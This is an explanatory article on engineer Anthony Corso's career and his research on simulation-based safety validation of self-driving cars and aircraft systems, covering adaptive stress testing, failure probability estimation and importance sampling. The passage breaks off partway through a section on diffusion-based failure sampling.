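# Anthony Corso: from aeronautics at Stanford to research on testing autonomous systems for safety

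## Who is Anthony Corso, and how did he come from aeronautics to AI safety?

Anthony Corso is an engineer who studies how to find failures of self-driving cars and aircraft systems in simulation and estimate how often they will happen in real use. He is a visiting scholar at Stanford University and co-founder and chief technology officer of Terra AI, which models the ground beneath mines and reservoirs.

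From 2021 to 2024 he was also executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. His work on AI safety is mostly about machines that move through the physical world, where a wrong decision can cause a crash. Little of it deals with chatbots or the long-term control of very capable AI.

### Education and early research

Corso earned a bachelor's degree in physics with an emphasis on computational methods in 2014 from Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering college in California, according to Stanford University's profile *Anthony Corso*. He published his first paper, on optics, that year. *Robust, Real-time, Digital Focusing for FD-OCM using ISAM on a GPU* (St. Marie, An and colleagues, 2014) describes work on a microscope that builds up an image from the interference of light waves. The team used a graphics processor to sharpen the out-of-focus parts of the image fast enough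 for real-time use.

He then earned a master's degree in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford in 2016. There he held a Stanford Graduate Fellowship and won the Nicholas J. Hoff award, which the department gives each year to its outstanding master's student. Hoff returned to Stanford in 1957 to start the department (Stanford University, 2021).

The Org's *Anthony Corso*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists two other early posts: research at NASA Ames Research Center, the space agency's laboratory in Silicon Valley, and co-founding a company called Xplicit Computing. These are harder to confirm because the entry gives no dates for either and Corso mentions neither in his own *Bio*.

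His doctorate ran from 2016 to April 2021, according to *Anthony Corso*, a page in Coursalytics' catalog of executive courses. His first paper published in those years, Tarantino, Goel and colleagues' *An electrostatic method to model the expansion of hypervelocity impact plasma* (2018), was unrelated to AI. He was the third of its five authors. Specks of dust and debris lighter than a billionth of a gram routinely hit spacecraft. Close, Lee and colleagues explain in *Hypervelocity Impact Plasma Measurements and Simulations* that if a speck travels faster than the speed of sound in the material it strikes, roughly 5 to 10 kilometers per second, the impact creates a plasma, a gas of charged particles, about as dense as the solid. The 2018 paper modeled how this plasma spreads from a surface with a positive voltage.

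Corso changed research topics partway through his doctorate and stayed in the same department. His list of *Publications* shows the change. The plasma paper appeared in September 2018. In 2019 he published two papers on adaptive stress testing, a method that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find likely failures of a simulated system. Nearly everything he wrote for the next three years concerned testing or verification.

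By then he belonged to the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, led by Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on decision-making under uncertainty. Corso later told Cerebral Valley, in *Terra AI is Shaping Our View of Earth's Subsurface*, that his doctoral work dealt with robotics and autonomous driving, "especially on safety and risk management". He complained that people often apply AI to the wrong problems and often deploy it too early, without rigorous validation. His thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), addresses the second problem by offering new ways to search for failures and describe them. Kochenderfer supervised it. Marco Pavone, who works on safety assurance for autonomous vehicles, and Dorsa Sadigh, who works on robots that interact with people, sat on the committee.

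Corso stayed at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher until 2024. During those years he began applying the laboratory's planning methods to underground carbon storage and geothermal energy, work that led to Terra AI.

### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

The center that Corso ran is part of Stanford's School of Engineering. It brings together professors from several departments and sells memberships to companies interested in their research. It is separate from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs.

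According to an undated prospectus from Corso's time, the Stanford Center for AI Safety consisted of four professors and their research groups: Kochenderfer, Sadigh, Clark Barrett and David Dill. Barrett and Dill worked on formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements. The center's topics were formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency, with no mention of language models. According to its *Executive Overview* (2026), the center now has at least 16 affiliated faculty members in seven departments, and the safety of large language models and other generative systems is one of its five research areas. Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao, who studies navigation, direct it jointly.

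Companies, government and philanthropy fund the center. In Corso's time, associate members paid $100,000 a year and core members paid $300,000. Fees now range from $50,000 to $300,000. The center lists Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the consulting firm Accenture as core members. Its federal sponsors are the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Other sponsors include Ford, Siemens, IBM, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Some of the money therefore comes from firms that build the kind of vehicle whose testing the center studies. Top-tier members help define research projects, but no member can keep the results private, because the center shares them with the public and releases its software as open source.

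The executive director is the center's link to these companies. Duncan Eddy, who held the post after Corso, told Emmi Pargament in *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, an interview for the Library of Congress, that the job was to represent the research of professors and students to interested companies. Eddy found that he would rather do the research himself, won grants for it, and had given up the directorship by April 2025. Corso did research while he was director, and lists 21 papers dated 2022 to 2024. The center's staff page, *Our People*, now lists Kiana Jafari as executive director. Some Stanford pages, including the university's profile of Corso, still show his old titles, but in his own *Bio* he gives 2024 as the end of both the directorship and his postdoctoral post.

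### Collaborators

Kochenderfer co-authored all but two of the papers Corso lists from 2019 on. Most of the other recurring co-authors spent time in the same laboratory.

Eddy told Pargament that Ritchie Lee, now a research scientist at NASA, started adaptive stress testing as a doctoral student, and that Corso and Harrison Delecki later developed it further. Corso wrote a 2020 paper with Lee on breaking up a traffic scene with many vehicles into smaller problems, and a 2023 paper with Delecki that treats the search for failures as a problem of statistical inference. Mark Koren was first author of the 2019 paper that set out the general formulation of adaptive stress testing.

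Sydney Katz worked with him mainly on perception. Their joint papers cover the verification of neural networks that steer by camera images, and a dataset for training systems to spot other aircraft. Robert Moss shared his interest in planning, and the two worked on BetaZero, an algorithm for choosing actions in sequence when the true state of the world is hidden. (The papers on social media data under the name Anthony Corso are by someone else.)

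Corso wrote *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) with Moss, Koren, Lee and Kochenderfer. The survey defines the terms of his field and reviews the ways to test machines that combine software with physical parts, such as cars, aircraft and planetary rovers. It appeared in a journal in 2021.

### The problem of safety validation

Aircraft engineers had to test for rare failures before carmakers did. An aircraft collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. The encounters in which it matters are so rare that engineers cannot wait for real ones to test it. Lee used adaptive stress testing to search simulated encounters for those that ended in a near collision. Self-driving cars presented the same problem, but with many more things that can vary, including other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians,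 weather, and the errors of the car's own sensors.

Suppose that a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian waits at the curb. Corso used a scene of this kind in his thesis, and it is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The car with its driving software is the *system under test*. A *disturbance* is a change in the environment that the tester controls: here, how the pedestrian speeds up or slows down at each moment, and how much error enters the car's measurements. A complete run of disturbances from start to finish is a disturbance trajectory, which Corso and colleagues write as x. The simulator takes x and produces a trajectory of states, s, which records where the car and pedestrian are at each step. Since the car's software and the rules of the simulation stay fixed, the disturbances determine everything:

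s = f(x)

The tester also needs a safety property ψ, an exact statement of what must always hold. In the crosswalk example, the distance between car and pedestrian must stay above zero. Engineers often write these properties in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities behave over time. In the survey's aviation example, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. If a run satisfies the property, then s ∈ ψ; otherwise, s ∉ ψ.

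A safety property requires that a bad event, such as a collision, never happens. It is suitable for testing because a single recorded collision refutes it. A liveness property requires that a good event eventually happens, such as a car reaching its destination. No finite recording can refute that, since the car might still arrive later.

*Safety validation* means checking whether a system satisfies its safety property in the environment where it will operate. The methods available depend on how much of the system the tester can analyze. If the tester can describe the system mathematically, it is a *white box*, and formal verification can either find a failure or prove that none exists. But formal verification has to account for every possible execution, which becomes impractical as systems grow. A *black box* is a system whose internals are unknown or too complex to reason about, so the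 tester can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Neural networks can be either kind, depending on their size. Researchers have proved properties of small networks by analyzing their weights, but a network with millions of weights is generally too large for this, even if its owner can read every one of them.

Corso chose black-box methods, which work on a wider range of systems but can't prove that a system is safe. A collision found by a black-box search shows that the simulated car can crash. If the search finds no collisions, additional runs increase confidence that the car is safe, but they can't make it certain.

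The survey divides the work into three tasks. Some invented numbers for the crosswalk show how they differ:

| What happens | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian crosses at a steady walk | 0.99 | No collision |
| The pedestrian hesitates, then crosses | 0.009 | No collision |
| The pedestrian turns back halfway | 0.0009 | Collision |
| The pedestrian sprints out just as a sensor misjudges the distance | 0.0001 | Collision |

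*Falsification* is the search for any disturbance trajectory that makes the system fail:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Either of the last two rows will do. Falsification ignores the probabilities, so it can find failures nobody had imagined, but it can just as easily find an event so unlikely that no engineer would redesign a car to prevent it.

*Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failure with the highest probability in the real environment:

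arg max p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Here p(x) is the probability of a disturbance trajectory (or the probability density, when disturbances vary continuously), which the tester obtains from expert judgment or data. The answer is now the pedestrian who turns back rather than the sprinter, although both cases end in a collision.

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system will fail under realistic disturbances:

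P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

1{…} equals one if the run ends in failure and zero otherwise, and E is the average over runs that follow the probabilities p(x). In the example, this average is the sum of the last two rows, 0.0009 and 0.0001, which is 0.001, or one collision in a thousand crossings. Corso and colleagues regard this as the important figure for acceptance and certification, but it doesn't show an engineer what to repair.

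The results of the second and third tasks are only as accurate as p(x), whereas a falsification result would still hold if p(x) were wrong. If real pedestrians turn back ten times as often as the tester assumed, the failure probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.009, even though the car has not changed.

Four rows are easy to check by hand, but a realistic simulation can have about 10³⁵ possible trajectories if the pedestrian chooses among five accelerations at each of 50 time steps. The systems that most need testing are often mature ones that fail very rarely, so random sampling may run for a long time without finding a collision. The tester also cannot examine the car on its own, because the safety property covers the car and pedestrian together.

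The usual remedy is to score every run, including the safe ones, with a cost function c(x) that falls as the run gets closer to failure. For collisions, the cost is commonly the miss distance, the closest that the two parties come to each other. A run in which the car misses the pedestrian by one meter then has a lower cost than one in which it misses by five, and the search can concentrate on variations of the closer run. Any run whose cost is below a set threshold counts as a failure. In most-likely failure analysis, the cost of a failed run becomes −p(x), so the search then looks for more probable collisions instead of closer contact.

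For properties in temporal logic, the corresponding score is called robustness. It measures how far a run is from breaking the rule and turns negative once the run has broken it. Robustness is hard to minimize because it can change abruptly and because a variable with large values, such as a distance in feet, can outweigh the others. For the first two tasks, the survey reviews three families of search method: general optimization, path planning and reinforcement learning. Estimating a small failure probability calls for importance sampling, which draws rare events more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for this.

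## What did his doctoral research add to the search for failures?

Corso started from adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning method. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) had used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They looked for likely failures because some crash is almost always possible, such as when an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment.

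Between 2019 and 2021, Corso changed what the method rewards, found a readable way to describe failures, worked out how to sample from all failures instead of searching for one, and reused the results of earlier tests.

### Adaptive stress testing as Corso found it

The method uses a simulator, an adversary and a reward. The simulator contains the car, its surroundings and the rules for how they move. It only has to reset the scene, advance it one step under a chosen disturbance, and report whether the run has ended. The adversary is a learning algorithm that chooses the disturbance at each step. It can be a tree search, which records the sequences tried so far, or a neural network. The reward is a number the adversary receives after each step, and its task is to maximize the total.

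Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define the reward by three cases:

| State of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system has failed | 0 |
| Time has run out without a failure | A large penalty, which can grow with the distance between car and pedestrian |
| The run continues | Proportional to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and more negative for rarer events. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reflects the probability of the whole sequence. For example, two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 have base-10 logarithms of −1 and −2. The total of −3 corresponds to 0.001, the probability of both. The large penalty for not crashing means that any crash scores higher than no crash, and the most probable crash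 scores highest.

Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can converge on a failure that is only locally optimal. Applying it to cars revealed two more faults in the method.

One problem with adaptive stress testing is that it finds crashes the car could not have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested a simulated car in three crosswalk scenes. In two of them, the pedestrian was to blame, and the collisions gave no guidance on how to improve the car. In the third, the car was at fault because its software ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. The team suggested adding a formal model of responsibility.

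The other fault is that once the adversary finds a crash that earns a high reward, it tends to keep producing small variations of that crash.

### Avoidable and varied failures

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues made two changes to the reward, one to address each fault. Peter Du, of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, contributed equally with Corso.

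To judge blame they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two co-authors published in 2017. No collisions would happen if everyone on the road followed the rules, so after a collision the rules can show who broke them. They begin with a minimum safe distance. If a car travels at speed v toward a pedestrian in its lane, reacts instantly and brakes at rate b, the safe distance is simply its stopping distance:

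d = v² / 2b

Corso and colleagues set the braking deceleration b to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so a car moving at 11 meters per second needs about 9 meters to stop. A similar calculation gives a safe sideways distance. The situation is dangerous when the car and pedestrian are too close in both directions, and the direction that became unsafe last determines the proper response. If the pedestrian is already in the car's path and the gap ahead becomes too short, the car must brake. If the pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the car only has to avoid moving sideways toward them.

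The new reward counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. The team trained one adversary with the rules and one without, and sampled 1,000 runs from each. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions produced without the rules. In every collision produced with them, the car had behaved improperly at some point, and in most it had done so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor error kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

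To reduce repetition, they added a trajectory dissimilarity term. The program cuts two paths into the same number of segments, finds the center of each segment and averages the distances between matching centers. The adversary then earns more for a failure whose path lies far from those it has already found. In the test, two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on either side, and a failure meant coming within half a meter. Both versions returned 25 failures:

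| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity term |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to something an engineer might fix. Pedestrians still caused the other 15, since the dissimilarity term does not depend on who is at fault. Corso and colleagues did not test the two changes together.

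### Describing failures in signal temporal logic

Even a relevant failure can be hard to understand. If six quantities vary at each of 50 steps, the record of a crash is a list of 300 numbers, and perhaps only a few of them matter. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for short descriptions that would each cover many crashes. They wrote these in signal temporal logic, but used it to describe the disturbances that make a system fail instead of the property it must keep. One of their formulas was:

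□[0, 0.36] (major speedup)

The square means "always", so the formula describes any run in which the other car speeds up hard throughout the first 0.36 seconds. A diamond in its place would mean "at least once".

They found the formulas by genetic programming, a search procedure modeled on natural selection:

1. Generate 1,000 random formulas from the grammar of the logic.
2. For each formula, draw a set of disturbance trajectories that satisfy it, and simulate them.
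3. Score the formula by the average probability of its trajectories, counting those without a collision as zero.
4. Carry over some of the better formulas, exchange parts between others, and replace parts of others at random.
5. Repeat for 30 generations and return the best formula.

To generate trajectories that fit a formula, the program converts the formula into the least restrictive constraints that make it true and draws everything else from the ordinary probabilities. Drawing trajectories at random and discarding those that don't fit would be slow. If a formula covers only the first 0.36 seconds, the other driver behaves as usual afterward. The resulting crashes therefore remain fairly probable.

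The main test was a left turn across the path of one other car. At each 0.18-second step, the other car did nothing unusual with a probability of 0.976. It could also speed up or slow down moderately (0.01 each), speed up or slow down hard (0.001 each), switch its turn signal (0.001), or change whether it was going to turn (0.001). For comparison, Corso and Kochenderfer used a simple form of importance sampling that made all seven options equally likely.

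In the first case, the self-driving car had time to turn before the other car arrived. Its software judged the gap from the other car's initial speed. The best formula was the one above, in which the other car accelerates hard at the start. The self-driving car crashed in 96.8% of runs that satisfied this formula, compared with 0.8% of runs under importance sampling.

In the second case, the other car approached at twice the speed, and the self-driving car should have waited. Under the best formula, the other driver signaled a turn and then went straight. The self-driving car predicted a turn and pulled out, and 99.4% of runs ended in a collision. In the third case, the other car approached from farther away and even faster. The formula required either a misleading signal or hard braking in the first two steps, and 16.4% of runs failed, compared with 0.18% under importance sampling.

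All three formulas expose the same weakness: the software uses the other driver's speed and signal to predict what that driver will do, and leaves too little margin in case the prediction is wrong. An engineer could act on that more easily than on a list of accelerations. But the percentages don't account for the computation the search required. A thousand formulas over 30 generations means about 30,000 evaluations, each with its own simulated runs, while the comparison method needed no search.

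Corso and Kochenderfer also tried a crosswalk scenario in which the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors varied continuously. Every run that satisfied the best formulas ended in a collision, compared with 13% and 8% of runs under importance sampling with two sets of assumed probabilities. These formulas were much narrower because they fixed some quantities at a single value for the whole run. One kept the pedestrian's acceleration close to zero, so the pedestrian crosses at a nearly constant pace and collides with the car.

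### The failure distribution

A formula describes one kind of failure, and adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely one. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, wanted to find all the important failures of a car. They tried to estimate the *failure distribution*, which is the probability distribution over all sequences of events that end in failure, given that a failure occurs:

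f(τ) = 1{τ ends in failure} p(τ) / P_fail

Here τ is a complete run, p(τ) is its ordinary probability, and P_fail is the overall probability of failure. In the earlier crosswalk example, the pedestrian turned back with a probability of 0.0009 and sprinted with a probability of 0.0001. Excluding the safe crossings and dividing by the total of 0.001 gives these two crashes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Every run drawn from this distribution is a crash, and common crashes are drawn more often than rare ones.

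The distribution over failures is also the ideal distribution for importance sampling, since an estimate based on it would have no random error. But as Corso and colleagues note in their survey, its formula contains P_fail, the probability of failure that the tester is trying to find.

There are far too many possible runs to list them all and rescale their probabilities, so Corso and colleagues built each run one step at a time. They assumed that the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. It equals 1 if s is a collision and 0 if the run has ended safely. In any other state, it is the average over what might happen next:

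v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′)

The sum covers every disturbance x, and s′ is the state that x leads to. The tester then draws each disturbance with this probability:

π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

The rule raises the probability of a disturbance in proportion to how much it increases the danger. Suppose that another driver either accelerates hard, with a probability of 0.02, or does nothing unusual, with a probability of 0.98. After the acceleration, the probability of a crash is 0.5. Otherwise it is 0.001. Then:

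v(s) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.01098

π(accelerate) = 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.91

The acceleration happens in 2% of ordinary runs but 91% of sampled ones. The other 9% of samples allow for crashes that begin with normal driving.

To see why the rule reproduces the failure distribution, multiply the probabilities of all the steps in a run from s₀ to s_N:

[p(x₁ | s₀) v(s₁) / v(s₀)] × [p(x₂ | s₁) v(s₂) / v(s₁)] × … × [p(x_N | s_N−1) v(s_N) / v(s_N−1)]

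Each intermediate v appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these terms cancel, leaving p(τ) v(s_N) / v(s₀). The denominator v(s₀) is P_fail, the probability of failure from the start. If the run ends in a crash, v(s_N) is 1, so the result is p(τ) / P_fail, which equals f(τ). If the run ends safely, v(s_N) is 0, so the rule never produces that run.

The tester therefore needs only v(s), which dynamic programming can compute by working backward from the collisions to the states that lead to them. Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams had used dynamic programming to estimate failure probabilities in 2010. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, lists proposing and analyzing this state-dependent way of sampling as a key contribution. The method requires the program to read the simulation's state at every step, which some forms of adaptive stress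 testing do not.

### Splitting a traffic scene into pairs

The number of states limits this approach. Corso and colleagues divided position and speed into 15 values each. Combined with lane and turn signal, this gave 900 states per car. Two cars have 810,000 combinations, which a computer can handle, but five cars have about 6 × 10¹⁴.

For five cars, they split the scene into four pairs, each with the self-driving car and one other vehicle. They solved each pair separately and combined the answers:

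ṽ(s) = w₀(s) v_base(s) + w₁(s) v₁(s) + … + w₄(s) v₄(s)

Each of v₁ to v₄ is the probability of failure in one pair. The weights w add up to one and change with the state, so the vehicle that poses the most danger at that moment can count most. A small neural network supplies v_base, which corrects for what the pairs leave out, such as a car that brakes for one vehicle and ends up in the path of another. The program learns the weights and the correction from runs of the full scene.

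The test was again a left turn with the same seven disturbances. For each method, the table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average log-likelihood of the disturbances in those collisions. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the disturbances were more probable.

| Method | Two cars: failure rate | Two cars: log-likelihood | Five cars: failure rate | Five cars: log-likelihood |
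|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (ordinary probabilities) | 0.008 | −0.311 | 0.0011 | −0.437 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.050 | −5.291 | 0.033 | −7.374 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | −0.452 | 0.0027 | −0.436 |
| Dynamic programming (with pairs for five cars) | 0.167 | −0.656 | 0.222 | −0.947 |

The new method found about 20 times as many failures as Monte Carlo sampling with two cars and about 200 times as many with five. Corso and colleagues report a gain of one to two orders of magnitude over their importance sampling baselines, which is true for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the failures it has found. Compared with uniform importance sampling, the new method found only about 3 times as many failures with two cars and 7 times as many with five. Its greater advantage over uniform sampling is that the failures it finds are more likely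 to occur, because the crashes found by uniform sampling include many rare events that had nothing to do with the collision.

In theory, every sampled run should end in a crash if one is possible from its starting position. The actual crash rates of 17% and 22% suggest that the estimates of v(s) were still rough, although some starting positions in the two-car test may have made a crash impossible.

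Two choices also limit what the experiment can show about real traffic. Corso and colleagues had no driving data for setting the disturbance probabilities, so they picked simple values that made larger disturbances rarer. Different values would change which crashes count as likely. The researchers also let only one of the other drivers deviate at each step, which cut the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28. The search therefore could not find a crash that requires two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment. It did find a crash in which a driver signaled a turn but went straight, a behavior that had also appeared in the temporal logic formulas.

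The experiment measured how many failures the method found but did not estimate the probability of failure, P_fail. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer later used state-dependent sampling to estimate it in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

### Reusing tests of earlier versions

Developers have to test a car again whenever they change its software, and most validation algorithms start from scratch each time. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) let the adversary reuse what it had learned from earlier versions. For each version, the adversary learns how much reward it can expect from each disturbance in each state. For a new version, it takes a weighted average of all the earlier estimates and a new one that it learns from scratch.

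These attention weights work like those that combined the pairs of cars. They depend on the state, so an old solution can get a large weight where the car still has its old flaw and a very small one where developers have fixed it.

In the driving tests, a car with a blind spot met a pedestrian at an intersection. In one series, the blind spot narrowed from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions, to imitate a product that improves. Another series had nine cars with blind spots of different widths and directions. Corso and Kochenderfer ran a similar pair of series on a gridworld, a simple board on which one agent tries to reach a goal without meeting another.

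An old solution may not work unchanged on a system with different flaws, but it may work after an adjustment. For example, reflecting and rotating a route across one board can make it fit another. The program therefore also learned a transformation to apply before and after each old solution.

The researchers counted the training steps each method needed to perform nearly as well as an adversary trained from scratch. Attention weights reduced that number more than tenfold in some cases for the improving car, and by half for some versions of the improving gridworld agent. On the gridworlds with different flaws, using the weights alone took more steps than training from scratch, but adding the transformations reduced the steps by up to 50%.

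Fine-tuning, which continues to train the network from the previous version, was less reliable. It gave the adversary a better start, but in three of the four series it ended up performing worse than training from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer retrained only the last layer of the network, and they suggest that the earlier layers had not learned features useful for the new task. Retraining the whole network might have worked better.

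The savings apply only to the new version, since the comparison assumes that earlier ones have already been tested. That is reasonable if every release needs a test anyway. The experiments also used separately trained networks as the old solutions. A developer who applied the method to every release would end up with networks that each contain all their predecessors, and might need to compress each one before reusing it.

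## What does he think simulated testing can show, and what did he do about its gaps?

Corso thinks simulated testing can build confidence in a system but can't prove it safe. He explained this view in the 2021 survey, in a Stanford AI Lab blog post about it, and in an interview for *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

In the interview, he compared the testing algorithm to a video game player who wins by making the car crash. Engineers hope the player loses. He argued that the longer the algorithm tries to cause a crash and fails, the more confident they can be in the car.

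Andrew Myers, who wrote the article, describes falsification as the standard for the most risk-averse industries, such as aviation. Corso said falsification does not suit city driving, where "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". Testers of self-driving cars therefore look for the most likely failures and estimate how often failures will happen.

In practice the two industries differ less than this suggests. Lee looked for likely failures when he tested ACAS X, and some aviation requirements are stated as probabilities. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites a limit as low as one failure per billion hours.

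Corso also told HAI that algorithms for testing whole systems were not yet enough, on their own, for formal approval. He was most excited by compositional validation, in which engineers test components such as the camera system separately and use the results to judge the whole. Corso and colleagues describe an example in the survey, by Dreossi and two co-authors. It narrows the search to scenes in which the car's perception decides the outcome:

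1. Simulate the car with perfect perception, and set aside the scenes in which it crashes anyway.
2. Simulate it with perception that is as bad as possible, and set aside the scenes in which it stays safe anyway.
3. Search the remaining scenes for images that the real perception network gets wrong.

### The tools available in 2021

Corso told HAI that only two of nine available tools did more than falsification. The survey's table of tools confirms the count:

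| Tools | Tasks beyond falsification | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo, Breach, FalStar | None | Open source |
| RRT-Rex, falsify | None | Not public |
| Reactis, TestWeaver | None | Commercial |
| AST Toolbox | Most-likely failure analysis | Open source |
| TrustworthySearch API | Failure probability estimation | Commercial |

The public could not get two of the nine tools that the article calls "available". Corso and colleagues compared the tools' features but did not run them against each other, although the article calls the tools "tested". They do report a 2019 competition that tried four of the tools on six benchmark problems. The most successful was falsify, which sometimes needed only one simulation after training, but it was one of the two tools the public could not get. The AST Toolbox came from Corso's own laboratory.

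### What a clean test record proves

In his post for the Stanford AI Lab, Corso left open how sure a tester can be that a system is safe after finding no failures. That depends on how the tester chose the simulation runs.

Suppose that the runs are independent and follow the real probabilities of the environment. If the system fails with probability P in each run, the probability that n runs are all safe is (1 − P)ⁿ. A tester who sees n safe runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, any P that would make this result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

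(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives P ≈ 3/n

A thousand safe runs therefore show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one failure per billion hours would take three billion simulated hours, or about 340,000 years of flight.

Corso and colleagues give a looser bound based on Hoeffding's inequality in the survey. By that formula, limiting the failure rate to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion safe runs. Hoeffding's inequality works for averages of any bounded quantity, so the bound doesn't get tighter when the failure rate is close to zero.

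An adversarial search that finds nothing gives no such bound. It chooses each run based on earlier ones, so a million runs may all be variations on a few scenes. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* that adaptive stress testing cannot guarantee safety if it finds no failures. The growing confidence that Corso described to HAI is reasonable as an engineer's judgment, but it is not quantified.

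The survey also suggests measuring how much of the space of possible disturbances the tests have covered. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. It needs no probabilities, but it is hard to compute in many dimensions. A tester can instead measure coverage of the simulator's states, but many states may be impossible to reach, so the score can stay low however long the test runs.

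Even three million random simulations are only as reliable as the simulator and its assumed probabilities. If the simulated pedestrians never run, the tests don't show what the car would do when a real pedestrian runs.

### The case for formal verification

A mathematical proof would avoid the sampling problem because it covers every case the model allows, including those a random test would take thousands of years to reach. It also doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each case is. This makes proof most attractive for the very low failure rates required in aviation.

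Corso replies that proofs don't scale. In the Stanford AI Lab post, he said black-box testing gives up formal guarantees to handle larger systems. This is a good reason to use black-box tests on such systems, but it doesn't make the results any stronger. Proofs also depend on a model, since they have to assume something about the environment.

Corso has also worked on verification. In 2021 he, Katz and several colleagues verified a neural network controller that steers using camera images. The set of images a camera might produce is hard to define mathematically, so they approximated it with a generative model. Their guarantee therefore covers only the images that the generative model can produce.

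### Estimating rare failures

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, tried to reduce the number of runs. They calculate that ordinary random sampling needs about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate to within 10%. They turned to importance sampling, in which q is the distribution that the tester draws from and p is the real one:

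P_fail ≈ (1/N) Σ w(τ), summed over the runs that fail, where w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ)

If a crash has a real probability of 0.0001 and the program samples it with probability 0.1, each sampled crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The program can therefore sample failures more often than they really occur and still estimate their real rate.

Corso's doctoral method for choosing q required a table of states, which limited it to small problems. The 2022 method trains a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the current state. At first, real failures are too rare to learn from, so the program treats the worst runs in each batch as failures. It then tightens the definition until only real failures count. The team tried a policy gradient version, which adjusts the network directly, and a value-based version, which first learns how likely each state is to lead to failure.

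They tested both on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright for 20 time steps while random forces pushed it. It fell in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. Each method had 50,000 runs to estimate this rate, and the team repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the true rate, using the best setting for each method:

| Method | Pushes of five fixed sizes | Pushes of any size |
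|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Value-based version | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Policy gradient version | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Ordinary sampling did badly because 50,000 runs contain only about one fall. The "true" rates came from five million ordinary runs, which would contain only 100 to 130 falls, so those rates are uncertain by about 10%. Errors of 0.10 and 0.11 are therefore about as small as this experiment could detect.

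One of the weaker results shows that such estimates can be consistent but wrong. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. When pushes could be of any size and the policy gradient version used a single network, it tended to find only one of the two directions and reported about half the true rate. The ten repeats agreed closely, so a tester who didn't already know the true rate would have had no reason to suspect an error. Using two networks, each specialized in one direction, reduced the error to 0.10, but nobody knows in advance how many ways a car can fail, and so how many networks to use.

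Both versions also failed in early trials that had many disturbances to choose at each step.

### Sampling failures with diffusion models

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, with Corso as fourth of six authors, took on larger problems in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). They used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. Their model generates disturbance trajectories, and the user can request one that brings the system to a given distance from failure.

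The model has few failures to learn from at the start, so the training moves toward them in stages:

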